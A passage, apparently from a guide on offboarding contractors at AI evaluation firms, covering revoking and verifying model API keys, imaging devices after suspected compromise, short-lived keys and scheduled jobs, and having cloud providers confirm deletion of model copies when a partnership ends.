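If anyone suspects theft or a compromised account, the firm should also save an exact copy of the laptop and servers before wiping them. METR did this in March with the researcher's server and laptop, after revoking the researcher's access. It also warned the developer concerned and had an outside security company check its findings.

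The developer has to verify the model keys because it can see whether anyone has used them from an unfamiliar address, while the firm can show only that a key has stopped working. Neither company can fully check the contractor's personal devices, so the best protection is to prevent the contractor from copying keys or transcripts onto them.

If everyone forgets to revoke a seven-day key, it will still stop working by the following Friday at the latest. But a scheduled job that automatically fetches new keys could maintain the contractor's access, so the table lists jobs separately.

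The same steps apply on a larger scale when a whole partnership ends or moves to a different account. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells customers who correct a faulty set-up to check whether the old one should be removed, and to wait for any pending removal before treating the new one as ready. A developer that stops offering a model through Bedrock would also need AWS to confirm it had deleted its copies, because the developer cannot access the accounts that hold them.
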